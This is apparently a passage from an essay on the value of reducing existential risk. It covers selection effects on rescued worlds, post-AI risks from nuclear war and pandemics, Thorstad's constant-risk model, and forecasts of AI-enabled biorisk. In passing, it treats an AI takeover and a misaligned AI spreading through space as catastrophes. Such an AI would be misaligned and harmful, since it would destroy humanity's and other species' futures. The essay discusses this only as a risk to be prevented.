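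| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Value given survival | 19% | 1% |

Averaging the two columns gives a risk of 20% and a value of 10%, as in MacAskill's main example. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the probability that the world is badly run is (0.5 × 0.38)/0.20, or 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore only about a fifth as valuable as one would estimate from the 10% average.

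The example is slightly more extreme than the supplement says, because well-run worlds are also more likely to survive without help. Worlds that survive without help have an average value of about 12%, so a rescued world is worth less than a sixth of that. Removing all the risk would gain only 0.38 percentage points instead of 2, and the ratio between the two shortfalls would rise from 36 to about 185.

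Real catastrophes may not fit this pattern. If a faulty radar nearly starts a nuclear war, the near miss is little evidence of how violent people are. A commenter on Trammell's post made this point, and he agreed that organizations working on nuclear security may prevent many accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Another commenter doubted that we can learn much about humanity from one reckless leader, because people differ and their behaviour depends on their circumstances. Efforts to prevent a war might also be a sign that a world is well run.

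A more dangerous world could also have a more valuable future if it avoids catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell suggest that the same amount of computing might achieve far more than we expect. AI would then become dangerous more quickly, but a good civilization could also create more value with each computer. So people who prevented an AI takeover would be more likely to have saved a world with unusually great potential. MacAskill and Trammell still think dangerous worlds are probably worse on balance, though they call this debatable.

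The cause of a catastrophe also affects what happens afterwards. MacAskill and Trammell think that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, it is more likely than not that another species would evolve and build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A misaligned AI system that spread through space might prevent that. Someone who cares about civilization in general, not only about humans, therefore has more reason to prevent the AI catastrophe than the pandemic.

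### Nuclear war and pandemics after AI

Expecting AI to bring a safe utopia weakens the long-term case for working on other dangers. If AI will soon either destroy humanity's prospects or protect them for good, nuclear war and pandemics threaten the long-term future only until that AI arrives. If together they carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and such AI is ten years away, the total risk left to prevent is about 1%.

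In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similarly stark forecast about nuclear weapons. Unless something unforeseeable happened, he expected the century to end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Instead it ended with many governments and thousands of warheads, and ordinary diplomacy continued to matter.

Dana thinks something like this could easily happen again. She gives mediocre worlds a 35% chance and troubled worlds a 15% chance, so half of all her probability is on worlds where ordinary dangers may continue. If nuclear war and pandemics carry the same 0.1% yearly risk in those worlds for another 50 years, they add

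0.5 × (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) = 0.5 × 4.9% ≈ 2.4 percentage points

of existential catastrophe. Dana's 25% already covers every cause up to the end of 2100, so the 50 years have to start in 2101. The extra risk raises her total to about 27.4% by 2150. Some of her original 25% may also come from wars and pandemics after AI arrives, which someone who expected a safe utopia would leave out.

The 0.1% is invented and probably high. Toby Ord's estimate for pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, is about 0.034% a year. At that rate, the 50 years would add only 0.8 points. Much of today's work would also have no effect so far ahead. Masks stockpiled in 2027 won't help anyone in 2120, but a treaty that removes most nuclear warheads might still make a war less deadly.

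These worlds may also have less value to lose. With the values used above, Dana's mediocre and troubled worlds are worth 1.2 on average, compared with 3.53 for all her worlds without catastrophe. If they never improve, preventing a catastrophe in one of them would do about a third as much good as preventing one in an average surviving world. But if a mediocre world in 2100 has a good chance of becoming a flourishing one by 2200, a nuclear war would destroy that chance too.

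Continuing danger makes improving the future less valuable, because there is less time to enjoy the improvement. A civilization that faces a 0.1% risk every year lasts about 1,000 years on average. The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this idea in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that under a wide range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes the simplest version of his model. Humanity faces the same risk r in every century, each century has a value of v if humanity survives to reach it, and we can change only this century's risk. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this and all later centuries is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The gain is therefore

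f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains why even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means the future we save is probably shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

The result would change completely if the danger ended after this century, because humanity could then have millions of safe years ahead. On the near-utopia reading, preventing a nuclear war before AI arrives is therefore enormously valuable, since humanity might lose a safe utopia in the war, but there is nothing left to prevent once AI has arrived. Dana has more catastrophes to prevent, though many of them would destroy much less.

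AI could also change the yearly risk. If it led to better defences that cut the risk in Dana's mediocre and troubled worlds to 0.01% a year, the 50 years would add only about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

But AI might also help terrorists. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the risk of existential catastrophe also rose fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, Dana would have to add 11 points instead of 2.4.

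We have no strong reason to expect the two risks to rise together, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is very far from ending civilization. These forecasts are more useful for estimating how likely a troubled world is. At 1.5% a year, at least one such epidemic would be more likely than not within 50 years. In a separate estimate for attackers acting alone, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, but that safeguards could lower the risk significantly.

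Wars can also affect the long-term future without ending it. A nuclear war in 2030 might determine which countries build advanced AI, and whether their governments are democratic. In the formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*, preventing that war would improve K as well as P. The improvement in K would not count under Maxipok, or for anyone who assumed that any survivors would reach a near-utopia.

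Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments have good reason to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even without considering the far future. They think democratic governments can't base their policies on the usual long-term argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Governments can instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives that a nuclear war would end.
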